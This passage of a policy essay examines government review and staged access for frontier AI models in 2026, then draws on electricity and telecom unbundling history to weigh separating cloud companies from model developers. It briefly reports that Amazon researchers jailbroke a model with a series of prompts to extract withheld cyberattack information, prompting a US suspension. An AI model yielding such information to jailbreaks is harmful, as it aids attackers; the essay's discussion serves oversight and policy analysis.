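Export law, not the voluntary framework, required Anthropic to obtain a licence. OpenAI's case is more difficult. The company changed its plans at the government's request, discussed its customers with officials, and launched broadly after they agreed. It did so two weeks after the Commerce Department had shown that it could act against a competitor. The Center for American Progress calls the treatment of Anthropic an implicit threat to every future model.

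Critics from other political traditions reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) claims that its writer predicted, when Trump signed the order, that it would become an involuntary approval system, and cites June's events as confirmation. Roytburg and Nolan quote Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, describing an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules.

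However, nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. The company may also have valued good relations with the government more than twelve days of sales. Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop any mandatory permit system without a statutory basis, which would have given OpenAI some bargaining power. On balance, GPT-5.6 went through something close to a licence, without the published tests and rights of appeal that normally come with one. A single release under a framework that did not yet exist is weaker evidence of how later releases will work.

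Much of the dispute is about procedure. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to act against a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Both object that officials can use an informal power selectively. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company was suing over it. In remarks quoted by Tom's Hardware, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that a government role in choosing partners could become a weapon against companies in conflict with the administration. There is no public proof that such a conflict motivated the June directive, but officials can't prove otherwise while the process is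 secret.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their deadline. An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

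*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the White House to publish its framework for reviewing AI models. The administration had shown the rules to large companies but had mostly left out open-source developers. This gives the large companies an advantage, because small developers can't prepare for a review when they haven't seen its rules. Leaving out open-source developers also makes the framework less protective, because review before release matters most for open weights, which nobody can withdraw afterward.

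The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know which models it covered. In December the administration announced firm dates for a separate accord with six companies. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments concern how companies monitor their models and do not settle who gets access to a new model first, or how an organisation left off the list can object.

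### Users in other countries

The second Commerce letter set an odd boundary on who could use Mythos 5. As Anthropic described the letter's list, a British power company could not use the model, but a British engineer at an American power company could if her employer was on the list. Yet attackers could exploit the same software flaw in either company. Anthropic's own programme, by contrast, had just admitted more foreign partners.

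The unpublished framework could also affect allied governments. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and its measurements are among the best public evidence on what new models can do. Conner notes that it is unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the institute might have to wait for public release to test new models, and other countries would lose an independent check on claims by American companies and officials.

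Countries without a leading AI developer are in a weaker position. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, written for an Indian policy newsletter, treats the events of June as a question of AI sovereignty, meaning how far a country controls the AI it depends on. A bank in Mumbai could have built its security work around Fable 5 and lost access to the model overnight because of a dispute that involved neither the bank nor its government.

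Foreign customers who are excluded can also turn to competitors. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the American restrictions could slow innovation at home and help Chinese companies sell rival models abroad. Those models may already be good enough for some defensive work, such as analysing an attack.

A government can reasonably exclude military intelligence services that would use a model against it. Excluding users by nationality is too crude, because it also shuts out defenders in allied countries. Admitting organisations through an allied government's cybersecurity agency would be more precise. The agency could vouch for its country's hospitals and utilities, and would lose credibility if it vouched carelessly.

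### A federal programme for defenders

The government can also use its influence to get access for defenders whom developers overlook. IAPS proposes a federal differential access programme in which a task force would identify the agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators that most need capable models. The White House budget office and the national cyber director would then negotiate with developers for access to current and future models.

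The case for this is clearest for software that the government writes or commissions for its own use. Companies such as Microsoft can repair their own products during the early-access period, but outsiders are neither responsible for federal code nor able to secure it. IAPS also wants the agreements to include cheaper models, because Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller ones. An operator monitoring thousands of systems might get more protection from a modest model that runs all day than from an excellent one it can afford to use only once a month.

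The order of 2 June already directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that it is unclear how agencies will pay for the expanded services.

Letting officials nominate defenders is less dangerous than letting them veto releases, because an official who can only add names may favour friends but cannot keep a rival's product off the market. A sensible division would let developers handle ordinary applications under published rules and let the government nominate additional defenders. The government would need a separate, temporary power to block a release, and Congress should set the limits of that power in law.

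### Safeguards against arbitrary admission

Whoever controls admission should publish the criteria before anyone applies, including the kinds of capability that trigger a review and what an organisation must prove to become a trusted partner. The authority can reasonably keep the questions it uses to test models secret, since developers could train a model to do badly on a test they had seen, and the questions might help attackers.

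A government should also publish what would justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has drafted a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are methods of getting around a model's safeguards. Using a scale like this, a government could announce in advance that it would require a repair if a jailbreak exposed one minor function, but would suspend the model if a jailbreak opened a wide range of attack functions. Anthropic benefits if the scale makes jailbreaks of its own models look minor, so somebody else should set the threshold for suspension.

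A refused applicant or suspended developer needs to know why. Anthropic had to work out for itself which jailbreak had caused the June directive, which made it harder to fix the problem or contest the decision. When the evidence is secret, the authority could explain the decision to the developer in confidence and publish a short summary after any flaw is fixed.

The authority also needs deadlines. US officials had worked with Anthropic on testing Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, yet the government intervened only after customers had the model. A deadline for objections would have moved any dispute to before anyone depended on the product. The government would still need an emergency power to suspend a model over dangers it discovers later, but a suspension could expire after 14 days unless officials renewed it with reasons. In ordinary reviews, the next stage should open on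 schedule if the authority misses its deadline. Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that the private reporting of software flaws matured once it had clear channels, timelines and legal protection for researchers.

The Center for American Progress wants courts to be able to review any restriction, and Congress to be able to override it, whichever legal power the government uses. Both processes would be too slow to correct an 18-day ban before it ended. A small panel with security clearance could examine secret evidence within a few days and order a temporary remedy. The courts could settle the legal questions afterwards. The same panel could hear appeals from organisations that a developer or agency had refused.

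A limit on the authority's own use of the model is the hardest safeguard to enforce. Three days after the executive order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The government is therefore a customer for the models it reviews, and the NSA decides which models are covered. An agency with 30 days of early access could find flaws in widely used software and keep them for spying instead of reporting them.

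The order allows for conditions on how the government uses a model during those 30 days, but does not specify them. The conditions could limit early access to testing and defence, and require agencies to report every flaw they find to the clearinghouse the order creates to coordinate repairs. An inspector outside the agency would have to check the logs, because the developer may be unwilling to accuse its own regulator.

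The choice of partners needs limits too. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuses the Democratic National Committee. Publishing the list of partners would expose that kind of favouritism. If naming a small utility would attract attackers, the authority could instead publish its sector and the criterion it met, and give its name to the inspector.

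## What separating network owners did in energy and telecoms

A government agency that reviews AI models and also wants to use them has a conflict of interest. Owners of electricity and telephone networks have a similar conflict when they also sell services over those networks, because competing sellers need the same networks to reach customers. Governments have tried remedies ranging from requiring separate accounts to forcing the sale of whole businesses. These remedies were meant to make competition fair, so their results are evidence about ownership but provide little evidence about security.

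### Why an owner would treat rivals badly

A company that owns the local wires and also sells electricity can overcharge a rival supplier for using them or connect the rival's customers slowly. It can also learn from connection requests which customers the rival is about to win.

In an invented example, a regulator caps the average network charge at £20 per megawatt-hour (MWh), which just covers the cost of the wires, but does not check what each supplier pays. A rival supplier is better at billing and customer service.

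| Cost per MWh | Company that owns the wires | Rival, fair charge | Rival, discriminatory charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale electricity | £50 | £50 | £50 |
| Use of the wires | £20 | £20 | £26 |
| Billing and service | £8 | £5 | £5 |
| Total | £78 | £75 | £81 |

With a fair charge, the rival can sell at £77 and win the customers. If the owner charges the rival £26 instead, the owner can sell at £80, keep the customers and make £2 per MWh. Customers then pay £3 more to the less efficient supplier.

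Because the owner's network earnings are limited, it can make a profit only by selling electricity itself, so it gains from keeping rivals out. Without the limit, it might prefer to keep the extra £6 and let the rival sell the electricity.

Equal charges don't solve the problem if the owner can move costs between its businesses. Suppose the owner still serves almost everyone and records half of its £8 billing cost as a network cost. If the regulator accepts this, every supplier pays £24 for the wires. The owner's total cost is still £78, but the rival's rises from £75 to £79, so the rival loses again. Ofgem had to deal with this problem in 2000, when it moved a significant share of costs from British companies' local networks to their supply businesses, according to *The arguments for and against ownership unbundling of energy transmission networks* (Pollitt, 2007).

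### Degrees of separation

Economists call these remedies "unbundling". The mildest is usually separate accounts, which would let a regulator find the misplaced £4 if it checked how the company had divided its costs. Separate management puts different people in charge of the network, but they still answer to the same board. *Ownership unbundling in electricity distribution* (Nillesen and Pollitt, 2008) ranks separate management as milder than separate accounts because it doesn't require the company to publish anything.

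Legal separation puts the network into its own company, with its own directors and accounts, but the parent still receives the profits. With an independent operator, the owner keeps the wires, but an organisation that doesn't sell electricity decides who can use them. Full ownership separation prevents anyone from controlling both the network and a company that sells energy or telecoms services over it. It is the only remedy that removes the incentive to discriminate, since the others make it harder to act on.

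The European Union's *Directive 2009/72/EC* (2009) required full separation of high-voltage transmission networks from March 2012, but allowed two alternatives if an energy company already owned the network in September 2009.

| Option | What the energy company gave up | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership separation | Control of either the network or its generation and supply businesses | Hold a minority stake without voting rights |
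| Independent system operator | Running the network, granting access and planning investment | Own the wires and collect a regulated income from them |
| Independent transmission operator | Day-to-day control of its network subsidiary | Own the subsidiary, receive its profits and influence its budget and borrowing |

The last option needed the most supervision. According to Elektor's *Charming unbundling*, the subsidiary could not share offices, computer systems or a brand with its parent, and the regulator had to approve commercial agreements between them. Under all three options, the network operator had to keep commercially sensitive information from any related energy business.

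### The break-up of AT&T

Until 1984, AT&T owned most of America's local telephone networks, the main long-distance network and a large equipment manufacturer. A rival such as MCI could build its own long-distance lines, but it needed AT&T's local lines at both ends of a call. Many MCI customers also had to dial a string of extra digits.

The US government sued AT&T in 1974, and the resulting break-up took effect on 1 January 1984. Seven regional companies took over the local networks, while AT&T kept long distance and manufacturing. The regional companies could not sell long-distance service, so they had little to gain from favouring one long-distance company over another. They also had to give AT&T's rivals connections as good as AT&T's own. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to about half by the mid-1990s.

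The break-up left the regional companies with monopolies over most local calls. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 tried to get them to open their local networks to competitors by letting them sell long-distance service to customers in their own regions if they met a 14-point checklist. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided state by state whether a company met it. For example, a company had to rent its lines to competitors and let customers keep their telephone numbers when they switched companies.

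The FCC rejected the early applications and first approved one in December 1999, for Bell Atlantic in New York. By the end of 2003, the regional companies had permission throughout their regions. The rule resembled a milestone in a staged release. Its weakness was that each company could earn the reward only once, and after that regulators had to rely on penalties to keep the local networks open.

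One regional company bought AT&T in 2005 and another bought MCI in 2006, so the same firms again owned both local lines and long-distance businesses.

AT&T's loss of market share does not prove that customers gained from the break-up. Pollitt cites a 2003 review by Crandall and Winston, who struggled to find consumer benefits in the best-known American cases of this kind, including AT&T. The rule on equal connections might have brought in competitors without a break-up, and better technology was making long-distance calls cheaper anyway.

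### BT and Openreach

Britain tried to change how BT, its main telephone company, behaved without making it sell the network. In 2005, BT gave the regulator, Ofcom, legally binding promises to avoid a fuller competition investigation. It moved its local lines into a new division, Openreach, which began work in January 2006 with its own management and brand. Openreach had to offer BT's retail businesses and their competitors the same products, at the same prices and through the same ordering systems.

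This arrangement, called functional separation, goes further than separate management because it also controls how the network treats its customers. If BT's own staff have to use the same ordering system as a competitor, BT suffers too when the system is slow.

The number of BT lines connected to competitors' equipment rose from a few hundred thousand at the end of 2005 to more than five million three years later. However, the price of renting a line had also fallen sharply around the time of the agreement, so not all of the growth can be attributed to Openreach.

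Equal treatment in daily business did not determine who decided where to build new networks. Ofcom concluded in 2016 that BT still had the incentive and the ability to favour its own retail businesses when making large investment decisions. In 2017, BT agreed to make Openreach a separate legal company with a mostly independent board. BT still owns Openreach and sets its overall budget.

### Evidence from transmission networks

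Energy transmission, the long-distance transport of electricity and gas, provides the best case for full separation, but even there the statistical evidence is inconsistent. In a review for Ofgem, Pollitt describes an Ernst & Young study in which industrial gas prices were about 15% lower in countries with a separate transmission operator. But countries with cheap gas may have been more willing to separate. Copenhagen Economics found that stricter separation was associated with lower prices for electricity but not for gas.

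Two studies of electricity in developed countries were less encouraging. Steiner found no link between separation and lower prices, though power stations were better used, and Hattori and Tsutsui found that separation seemed to raise prices. Neither study tested separate ownership by itself, because Steiner counted separate accounts as separation, while Hattori and Tsutsui also counted legal separation and American independent operators.

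Pollitt therefore relied mainly on case studies of nine places with leading electricity reforms, including Britain, Argentina, Chile, the Nordic countries and Texas. In all nine, the organisation running the transmission system was independent of the companies generating electricity. He also noted that none of the disappointing reforms he considered, such as those in Germany and California, had a fully separate company that both owned and ran the network.

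Pollitt considers this evidence compelling, but he chose the nine cases for their success and then looked for what they had in common. The cases also support independent operation more clearly than separate ownership, because New York, Texas and PJM, a large regional market in the eastern United States, all relied on independent operators that did not own the lines.

His best argument for going further concerns investment. In Chile, the largest generator, Endesa, also owned the transmission business, and it delayed new lines that would have helped its rivals. In PJM, congestion costs, which arise when full lines force the system to use more expensive power stations, were 7.7% of total billing in 2006. An independent operator can give everyone fair use of the existing lines, but it may struggle to get new ones built if their owner profits from the shortage. Ofcom made a similar complaint about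 BT.

### Forced separation in New Zealand and the Netherlands

New Zealand and the Netherlands went further by forcing companies to separate their local distribution networks, which carry electricity to homes and businesses. New Zealand's 1998 law made companies choose between owning wires and selling or generating electricity. Most kept the wires and sold their customers to other suppliers within a year. The Netherlands passed its law in 2006, and the first large companies split in 2009.

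Nillesen and Pollitt (2021), in *Ownership Unbundling of Electricity Distribution Networks*, compared averages before and after separation in both countries.

| Measure | New Zealand, 1995–98 | New Zealand, 1999–2006 | Netherlands, 2006–09 | Netherlands, 2009–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market share of the three largest suppliers | 37% | 70% | 81% | 82% |
| Suppliers' gross profit margin | 21.1% | 22.2% | 9.9% | 13.2% |
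| Minutes without power per customer per year | 125 | 77 | 25 | 22 |
| Networks' gross profit margin | 48.9% | 61.8% | 45.0% | 46.4% |

None of the Dutch changes was statistically significant. In New Zealand, every change in the table was significant except the one in suppliers' margins.

New Zealand separated electricity supply from the wires to increase competition, but the number of suppliers fell from 36 to 11 between 1998 and 1999. Generators bought most of the supply businesses for sale, so companies ended up combining supply with power stations instead of wires.

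The last large independent supplier, On Energy, shows why this happened. In 2000 it served more than 20% of the retail market but had only 5% of generating capacity. Most of New Zealand's electricity comes from hydropower, and in the dry winter of 2001 wholesale prices rose to as much as four times normal. On Energy had to buy at those prices, and its owner soon sold its customers to two state-owned energy companies. A supplier with enough power stations would have offset much of its retail losses with profits from generation.

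The networks did better, with operating costs falling by about a quarter, from 2.1 to 1.6 New Zealand cents per kilowatt-hour. Some of this probably came from mergers, because the number of network companies fell from 43 to 28 and their average size doubled between 1995 and 2007. Nillesen and Pollitt also found in 2008 that customers lost power for less time after separation, but they could not show that separation was the cause. Their figures on how often power failed are contradictory, with the 2008 figures showing interruptions becoming less frequent and the 2021 figures showing them becoming more frequent.

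Separation cost the New Zealand companies about NZ$267 million, or NZ$237 per customer, in 2007 prices. The researchers based this estimate on three companies with about half the market. Part of the cost came from electricity contracts that the companies had to sell cheaply, so the buyers gained some of what the sellers lost.

Nillesen and Pollitt conclude that the benefits were too small to justify interfering with ownership, but their own figures make this less clear. A saving of half a cent on each kilowatt-hour delivered in 1995 comes to about NZ$120 million a year, which would repay the one-off cost in a little over two years if separation had caused all of it. Customers saw little of the saving because the networks' profit margins rose by 13 percentage points. New Zealand had no regulator setting network prices at the time. A regulator with that power could have made the networks pass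 on more of the saving, and might have forced companies to cut costs without separating them.

Dutch customers got even less for the money. Splitting the companies cost about €70 per customer, and lower credit ratings added an estimated €2 per customer a year in borrowing costs. Foreign companies that owned networks in their home countries could still sell electricity in the Netherlands, and they served about 60% of Dutch retail customers.

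New Zealand later relaxed its rules. A 2007 government proposal would have required separation only where a company's wires and its supply or generation business were in the same area. This makes sense, because a supplier can't use its wires in Auckland to harm a rival in Christchurch.

### What joint ownership saves

A company that owns several parts of the system can share staff and computers, plan power stations and lines together, and protect itself against price swings. Pollitt cites a survey by Michaels in which 11 of 12 studies found benefits from joint ownership in electricity.

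The size of the loss depends on which businesses a government separates. In *Vertical Economies and the Costs of Separating Electricity Supply*, Meyer (2012) distinguishes four ways of dividing an electricity company. He finds that, besides coordination, a main source of savings is the protection against market risk that comes from keeping generation and retail together. On Energy lacked this protection. In an earlier survey, summarised in *The Trade-off Between Static and Dynamic Efficiency in Electricity Markets* (Gugler, Rammerstorfer and Schmitt, 2011), Meyer put the efficiency loss for divided companies at up to 17%, depending on where they were divided. He preferred independent operators as a compromise.

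Nillesen and Pollitt found a similar imbalance when they reviewed 23 papers on separating local electricity networks. Of the 20 that considered costs, 16 were unfavourable to separation and two favourable. The 12 that considered competition were more evenly divided, with three favourable, four inconclusive and five unfavourable. Denmark's energy industry association funded the review while the Danish government was considering separation. Pollitt had reached a much more positive view in 2007, but he was writing about transmission networks for a regulator.

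### Did separation reduce investment?

Gugler and colleagues studied electricity investment in 16 European countries from 1998 to 2007. They measured each year's investment as a share of the existing stock of power stations, lines and other equipment, and found an average of 8.8%. Nine countries separated ownership of transmission during the period and five never did, so the researchers could compare changes in the two groups. They also allowed for electricity prices, other reforms and lasting differences between countries.

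One study found that ownership separation lowered the investment rate by about five percentage points, more than half the average rate. A later version, with data up to 2008, also found that separation reduced investment (Gugler and colleagues, 2013). One possible reason is that a network owner that also sells electricity gains sales from a better network, while a separate owner may not.

This finding is a reason for concern about investment across the industry. It does not show that the wires deteriorated, because the researchers combined spending on power stations, transmission and local networks. A separate study by Nardi, which they cite, found that grid investment was higher after separation but quality suffered. Lower total investment might also be an improvement if companies had been building too much. In the same combined data, opening a wholesale market was associated with more investment,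 so reform does not have to discourage it.

There is also a theoretical argument for legal separation. Cremer, Cremer and De Donder reasoned that a parent company will invest more in its network if its other businesses benefit. Pollitt objected that their model ignores the information the parent can gain about its rivals. The model also can't explain why companies that own both power stations and lines have reportedly built too few lines. Owning both can encourage a company to build lines that help its customers and discourage it from building lines that help its competitors.

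### Opening a market before separating the network

The effects of separation are hard to isolate because governments often privatise companies, appoint a regulator and open the market at about the same time. Countries that separate may also be better governed to begin with, so their markets might have worked better whoever owned the networks. Pollitt cites a study by Van Koten and Ortmann which found that, among the 15 older members of the European Union, those with less corruption had stricter separation laws.

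Markets where customers could choose a supplier before the network was separated help a little in judging the effect of separation. New Zealand abolished local supply monopolies under laws passed in 1992, six years before it forced companies to separate their networks from supply. In 1998, suppliers from outside an area still had only about 5% of its market, but their share rose to about 26% within a few years. This looks like strong evidence for separation.

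However, in April 1999 the industry also introduced load profiles, which spared suppliers the cost of special meters. According to Nillesen and Pollitt, the earlier metering arrangements had cost new suppliers more than they could earn from a customer. The government had also split the largest generator into three competing companies. Any of these changes could have brought in new suppliers.

Britain's household market had load profiles from the start, and the regional companies lost customers quickly while they still owned both the local wires and the established supply businesses. Britain also had price controls and an active regulator, which New Zealand lacked in 1998. The comparison suggests that competition can begin without full separation of local wires, provided that a regulator controls network charges and switching is cheap.

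Weak separation may have slowed competition in Japan, but it didn't prevent it. Large users could choose a supplier from 2000, but the regional utilities kept their networks, and a decade later new suppliers had won only a few per cent of the market open to them. Japan did not require legal separation until April 2020. By then new suppliers already had more than a tenth of the market, helped by its opening to households in 2016.

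Britain also offers a comparison within one country, because seven of its fourteen regional companies separated the ownership of their wires and supply businesses. Davies and Waddams Price, whose study Nillesen and Pollitt summarise, found that established suppliers lost customers more slowly where they still owned the wires. In any one year, the market share of suppliers that kept their wires was on average more than 8% higher than that of separated suppliers. All fourteen had the same national regulator, which makes this better evidence than most comparisons between countries. But the companies chose whether to separate, and those expecting to lose customers anyway may have been more willing to sell.

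## Whether to separate AI infrastructure owners from those who sell access

A British regional electricity company owned the local wires and sold power to the people connected to them, so a regulator could see where to divide it. The ties between AI businesses are more complicated. One firm can own data centres, develop its own model, hold shares in a rival developer, resell that rival's model and get early access to it. In a staged access regime, such a firm may receive a capability before its competitors and control the computers on which those competitors later use it.

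### Who owns what

Amazon and Google together owned 28% of Anthropic when its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, took the figures from the company's prospectus.

| Cloud company | Its own models | Shares in Anthropic | Sells Claude through its cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nova | 14.6% | Yes |
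| Google | Gemini | 13.4% | Yes |
| Microsoft | Several competing models | Bought some alongside the public offering | Yes |

Nvidia and several other chip companies bought shares alongside Microsoft. Microsoft, which competes with Claude, was also among the first partners in Project Glasswing, which gave it early access to a Claude model.

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through a single special share. Amazon also has no board seat or observer, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. Amazon therefore can't use its shares to make Anthropic admit it to an access class.

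The contracts probably give the cloud companies more influence than the shares do. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and about $121 billion with Google by July 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. That averages about $28 billion a year while both contracts run, compared with revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic can leave the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it. Anthropic also depends on the cloud companies to reach customers. Their marketplaces brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

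Amazon has mixed incentives because it sells its own model, Nova, and owns shares in Anthropic, which makes Claude. Suppose each sale of a model earns its developer $100 in profit. Leaving aside the fees Amazon earns as a host and reseller, it gains $100 from Nova and loses $14.60 through its Anthropic shares when a customer moves from Claude to Nova. It gains $14.60 when a customer moves from an OpenAI model to Claude. On these figures, Amazon would most like to sell its own model but would rather lose a sale to Anthropic than to OpenAI, though the fees could change that order.

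Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". The FTC (2025), a US competition regulator, had already published a staff report on partnerships between the largest cloud companies and AI developers. Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry behind the report, has since called the conflicts in Anthropic's case deep.

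### Amazon in June 2026

Amazon had several of these roles when the US government cut off Fable 5 in June 2026. The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* identified Amazon as both Anthropic's main cloud backer and the source of research on Fable.

Reports about that research rely heavily on unnamed sources. *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, a Financial Express summary of other outlets' reporting, reports that Amazon's researchers used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that Fable was supposed to withhold. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026) relies on one unnamed source for its account of the chief executive's warning. The source said that other technology leaders had raised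 concerns too. Amazon would not confirm the warning, but said that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

It is unclear whether Amazon tested Fable on its own initiative. A source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback. Anthropic did not name Amazon in its statement. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and agreed with Anthropic that the research revealed no risks beyond those of other public models.

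None of this proves that Amazon had a commercial motive. The suspension removed a competitor to Nova, but it also threatened the value of Amazon's shares in Anthropic and its income from selling Claude. Amazon's warning may have been useful, but its conflict of interest made the warning harder to trust, because outsiders would have struggled to tell an honest warning from a self-interested one.

Amazon's Bedrock service now sells OpenAI's models as well as Claude, so a staged OpenAI release could reach customers through Amazon. OpenAI had not named any of the customers in GPT-5.6's limited preview when the Los Angeles Times reported its launch in late June. The newspaper's report does not establish that Amazon had access to the model or hosted it for anyone else. A public list of early customers and hosts would have shown whether Amazon did either.

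### How a window makes the conflict worse

Releasing a model in stages can give a cloud company a head start as a user, which releasing it to everyone on the same day would not. Suppose a developer admits a cloud company to the first class so that it can repair the software running its data centres, which is a good reason to admit it. Over the next three months, the company's engineers could also learn which tasks the model does well and build a security product around it. They could start selling that product on the day the second class gets access, when a rival cloud company would only be starting work. This is an inference from the company's incentives, but an ordinary security requirement would not prevent it.

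A company that hosts a staged model can also learn from the release without belonging to any access class. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud partners can see its prices and commercial terms on their platforms, and may gain insights that help their competing products. A host could learn from its billing records which hospitals and power companies had qualified for access and how heavily they used the model. Its sales staff could then offer those organisations its own model. Encryption can hide what customers ask a model, but the host still needs to know how much computing capacity to provide and whom to charge.

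The host can also decide who gets scarce computing capacity. Lichtenberg reports that the prospectus warns that cloud companies may put their own needs first, or those of Anthropic competitors they have invested in. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* says the FTC found that large cloud companies had given big companies they had invested in priority over smaller start-ups for scarce chips.

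Favouritism of this kind would be hard to detect in a staged release, because real capacity shortages also cause delays. OpenAI cited a shortage when it limited access to GPT-6 Astra in the first days. If a rival's second access class opens on time but its members can't get enough capacity to use the model, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the host ran short or favoured its own model.

### Separation and equal access

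In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) divide the AI industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They suggest separating cloud computing from models and applications, so that a company renting out computing capacity would have no model of its own to favour. They compare this to the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred American railways from carrying most goods produced by companies in which the railways had a stake. They leave open whether cloud companies could keep designing chips.

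The main practical argument for separation is that it is easier to enforce than equal treatment of customers. To enforce separation, a regulator only has to establish that a company is in a forbidden line of business. To enforce equal treatment, it has to compare prices and service, or wait for complaints from customers who may be afraid to accuse a company they depend on.

The alternative is a nondiscrimination rule, under which a cloud company could keep its own models but would have to accept all customers, publish uniform prices and treat its own model business like any other customer. Narechania and Sitaraman think this may be less effective than separation at stopping a company from favouring its own products. They also think the rule would be useful alongside separation, because a separated company could still refuse customers or overcharge them.

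They would consider applying equal access to the models themselves. Taken literally, that would prohibit staged access, since a developer that admits a browser maker in March and a student in December is not accepting everyone. A narrower version of the principle could let a developer treat access classes differently on published security grounds, but forbid it to favour its investor over the investor's rivals within a class.

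Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest making it easier to switch between cloud companies, for example through a common way for software to call different models. A government could also offer its own cloud service, giving researchers and small developers an alternative to the large companies. In a staged release, either measure would help a developer whose cloud company gave it too little capacity.

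### A legislative design for cloud computing

Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator proposes a law that combines six measures:

- structural separation
- neutrality between customers
- rules that let customers move their data and connect different services
- official status for cloud computing as critical infrastructure
- restrictions on foreign adversaries owning or controlling American providers
- a duty to verify who customers are

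The rule on moving data would address the fees that cloud companies commonly charge customers to move data out. These can reach thousands of dollars, although bringing data in is free. A water company might qualify for a model on one cloud but keep its maintenance records on another. It might then have to pay to move the records, or choose a worse model to avoid the charge.

The last three measures deal with security, which most rules for opening electricity markets did not have to consider. Verifying customers could help cloud companies trace misuse of open-weight models, because someone who has downloaded a model may still need to rent processors to run it. It would not help if that person used their own hardware or a provider the law did not cover.

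### AI Now's variants

The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists several forms of structural separation, which would have different effects. The second and third columns below are inferences from current ownership links.

| Possible rule | What it might change | What it might leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies may not take part in the market for foundation models | Amazon would have to choose between its cloud and Nova | Its Anthropic shares, unless the law counted a minority stake as taking part |
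| Big Tech companies must sell their cloud businesses | Amazon's shop and cloud would have different owners | The new cloud company could still develop models |
| Model developers may not enter other AI markets | Anthropic could not compete with customers that build applications on Claude | A cloud company could still favour one developer it hosts |
| Chip designers may not invest in AI developers | Nvidia could not hold Anthropic shares, and Amazon and Google might also have to sell theirs because they design chips | Contracts for computing capacity |

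AI Now also wants closer scrutiny of mergers and partnerships, and clear rules against large cloud companies favouring their own products. Such rules would let a regulator act before a company had harmed a competitor.

A law aimed only at shareholdings would miss much of the problem. If Amazon sold all its Anthropic shares, Anthropic would still owe it at least $110 billion for computing over the life of the contract, and Amazon would still host and resell Claude. Amazon might even treat Anthropic worse after the sale, because it would no longer lose money through its shares when a customer moved from Claude to Amazon's own model, Nova.

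### The case that AI is not a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly exists when one firm can supply a whole market more cheaply than several firms could. If C is the cost of producing a given quantity, then for any way of dividing production between two firms:

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Local wires fit this description. AI models may appear to fit it too, because training one is expensive and answering another question is cheap.

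Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reject the comparison. Training the best model costs an enormous amount, but matching it about six months later is much cheaper. They expect fast followers to keep turning frontier capabilities into cheap products. They also argue that a large user base no longer secures a developer's lead. Developers now depend less on user data because they improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks in virtual environments and training reinforces what works.

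Goldstein and Salib add that some market power may be useful because the prospect of profit encourages innovation, as it does with patents. In their view, even if AI developers did acquire market power, the best response might be to do nothing for now. They consider utility-style controls on price and quality especially likely to make models worse and more expensive in the long run.

Goldstein and Salib's argument is a good reason not to regulate the price of models as if they were electricity. It is a weaker reason not to separate cloud companies from those that sell access to models, because they deliberately leave cloud computing and ownership across layers out of their analysis. Dozens of developers could compete fiercely while most rented computers from the same few companies. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) estimates that three companies control about two-thirds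 of the world's cloud computing capability. It also cites research in which closed models accounted for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, although open models were often cheaper and increasingly comparable. Fast followers may therefore put less pressure on the leaders than their technical results suggest.

If a company is denied access to a model for three months, a competitor that matches the model after six months comes too late to help it. But the competitor does limit how long the favoured company can profit from its lead, which weakens the case for a remedy as permanent as breaking up a company.

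### What equal access cannot fix

Cohen raises a different objection in *Public Utility for What?*. She argues that utility regulation is good at deciding who may use infrastructure but much less good at governing how companies build it and what goes into it. She focuses on the huge datasets behind AI models and connects them to two problems that giving everyone the same access does not solve: models present invented information as fact, and they produce antisocial content.

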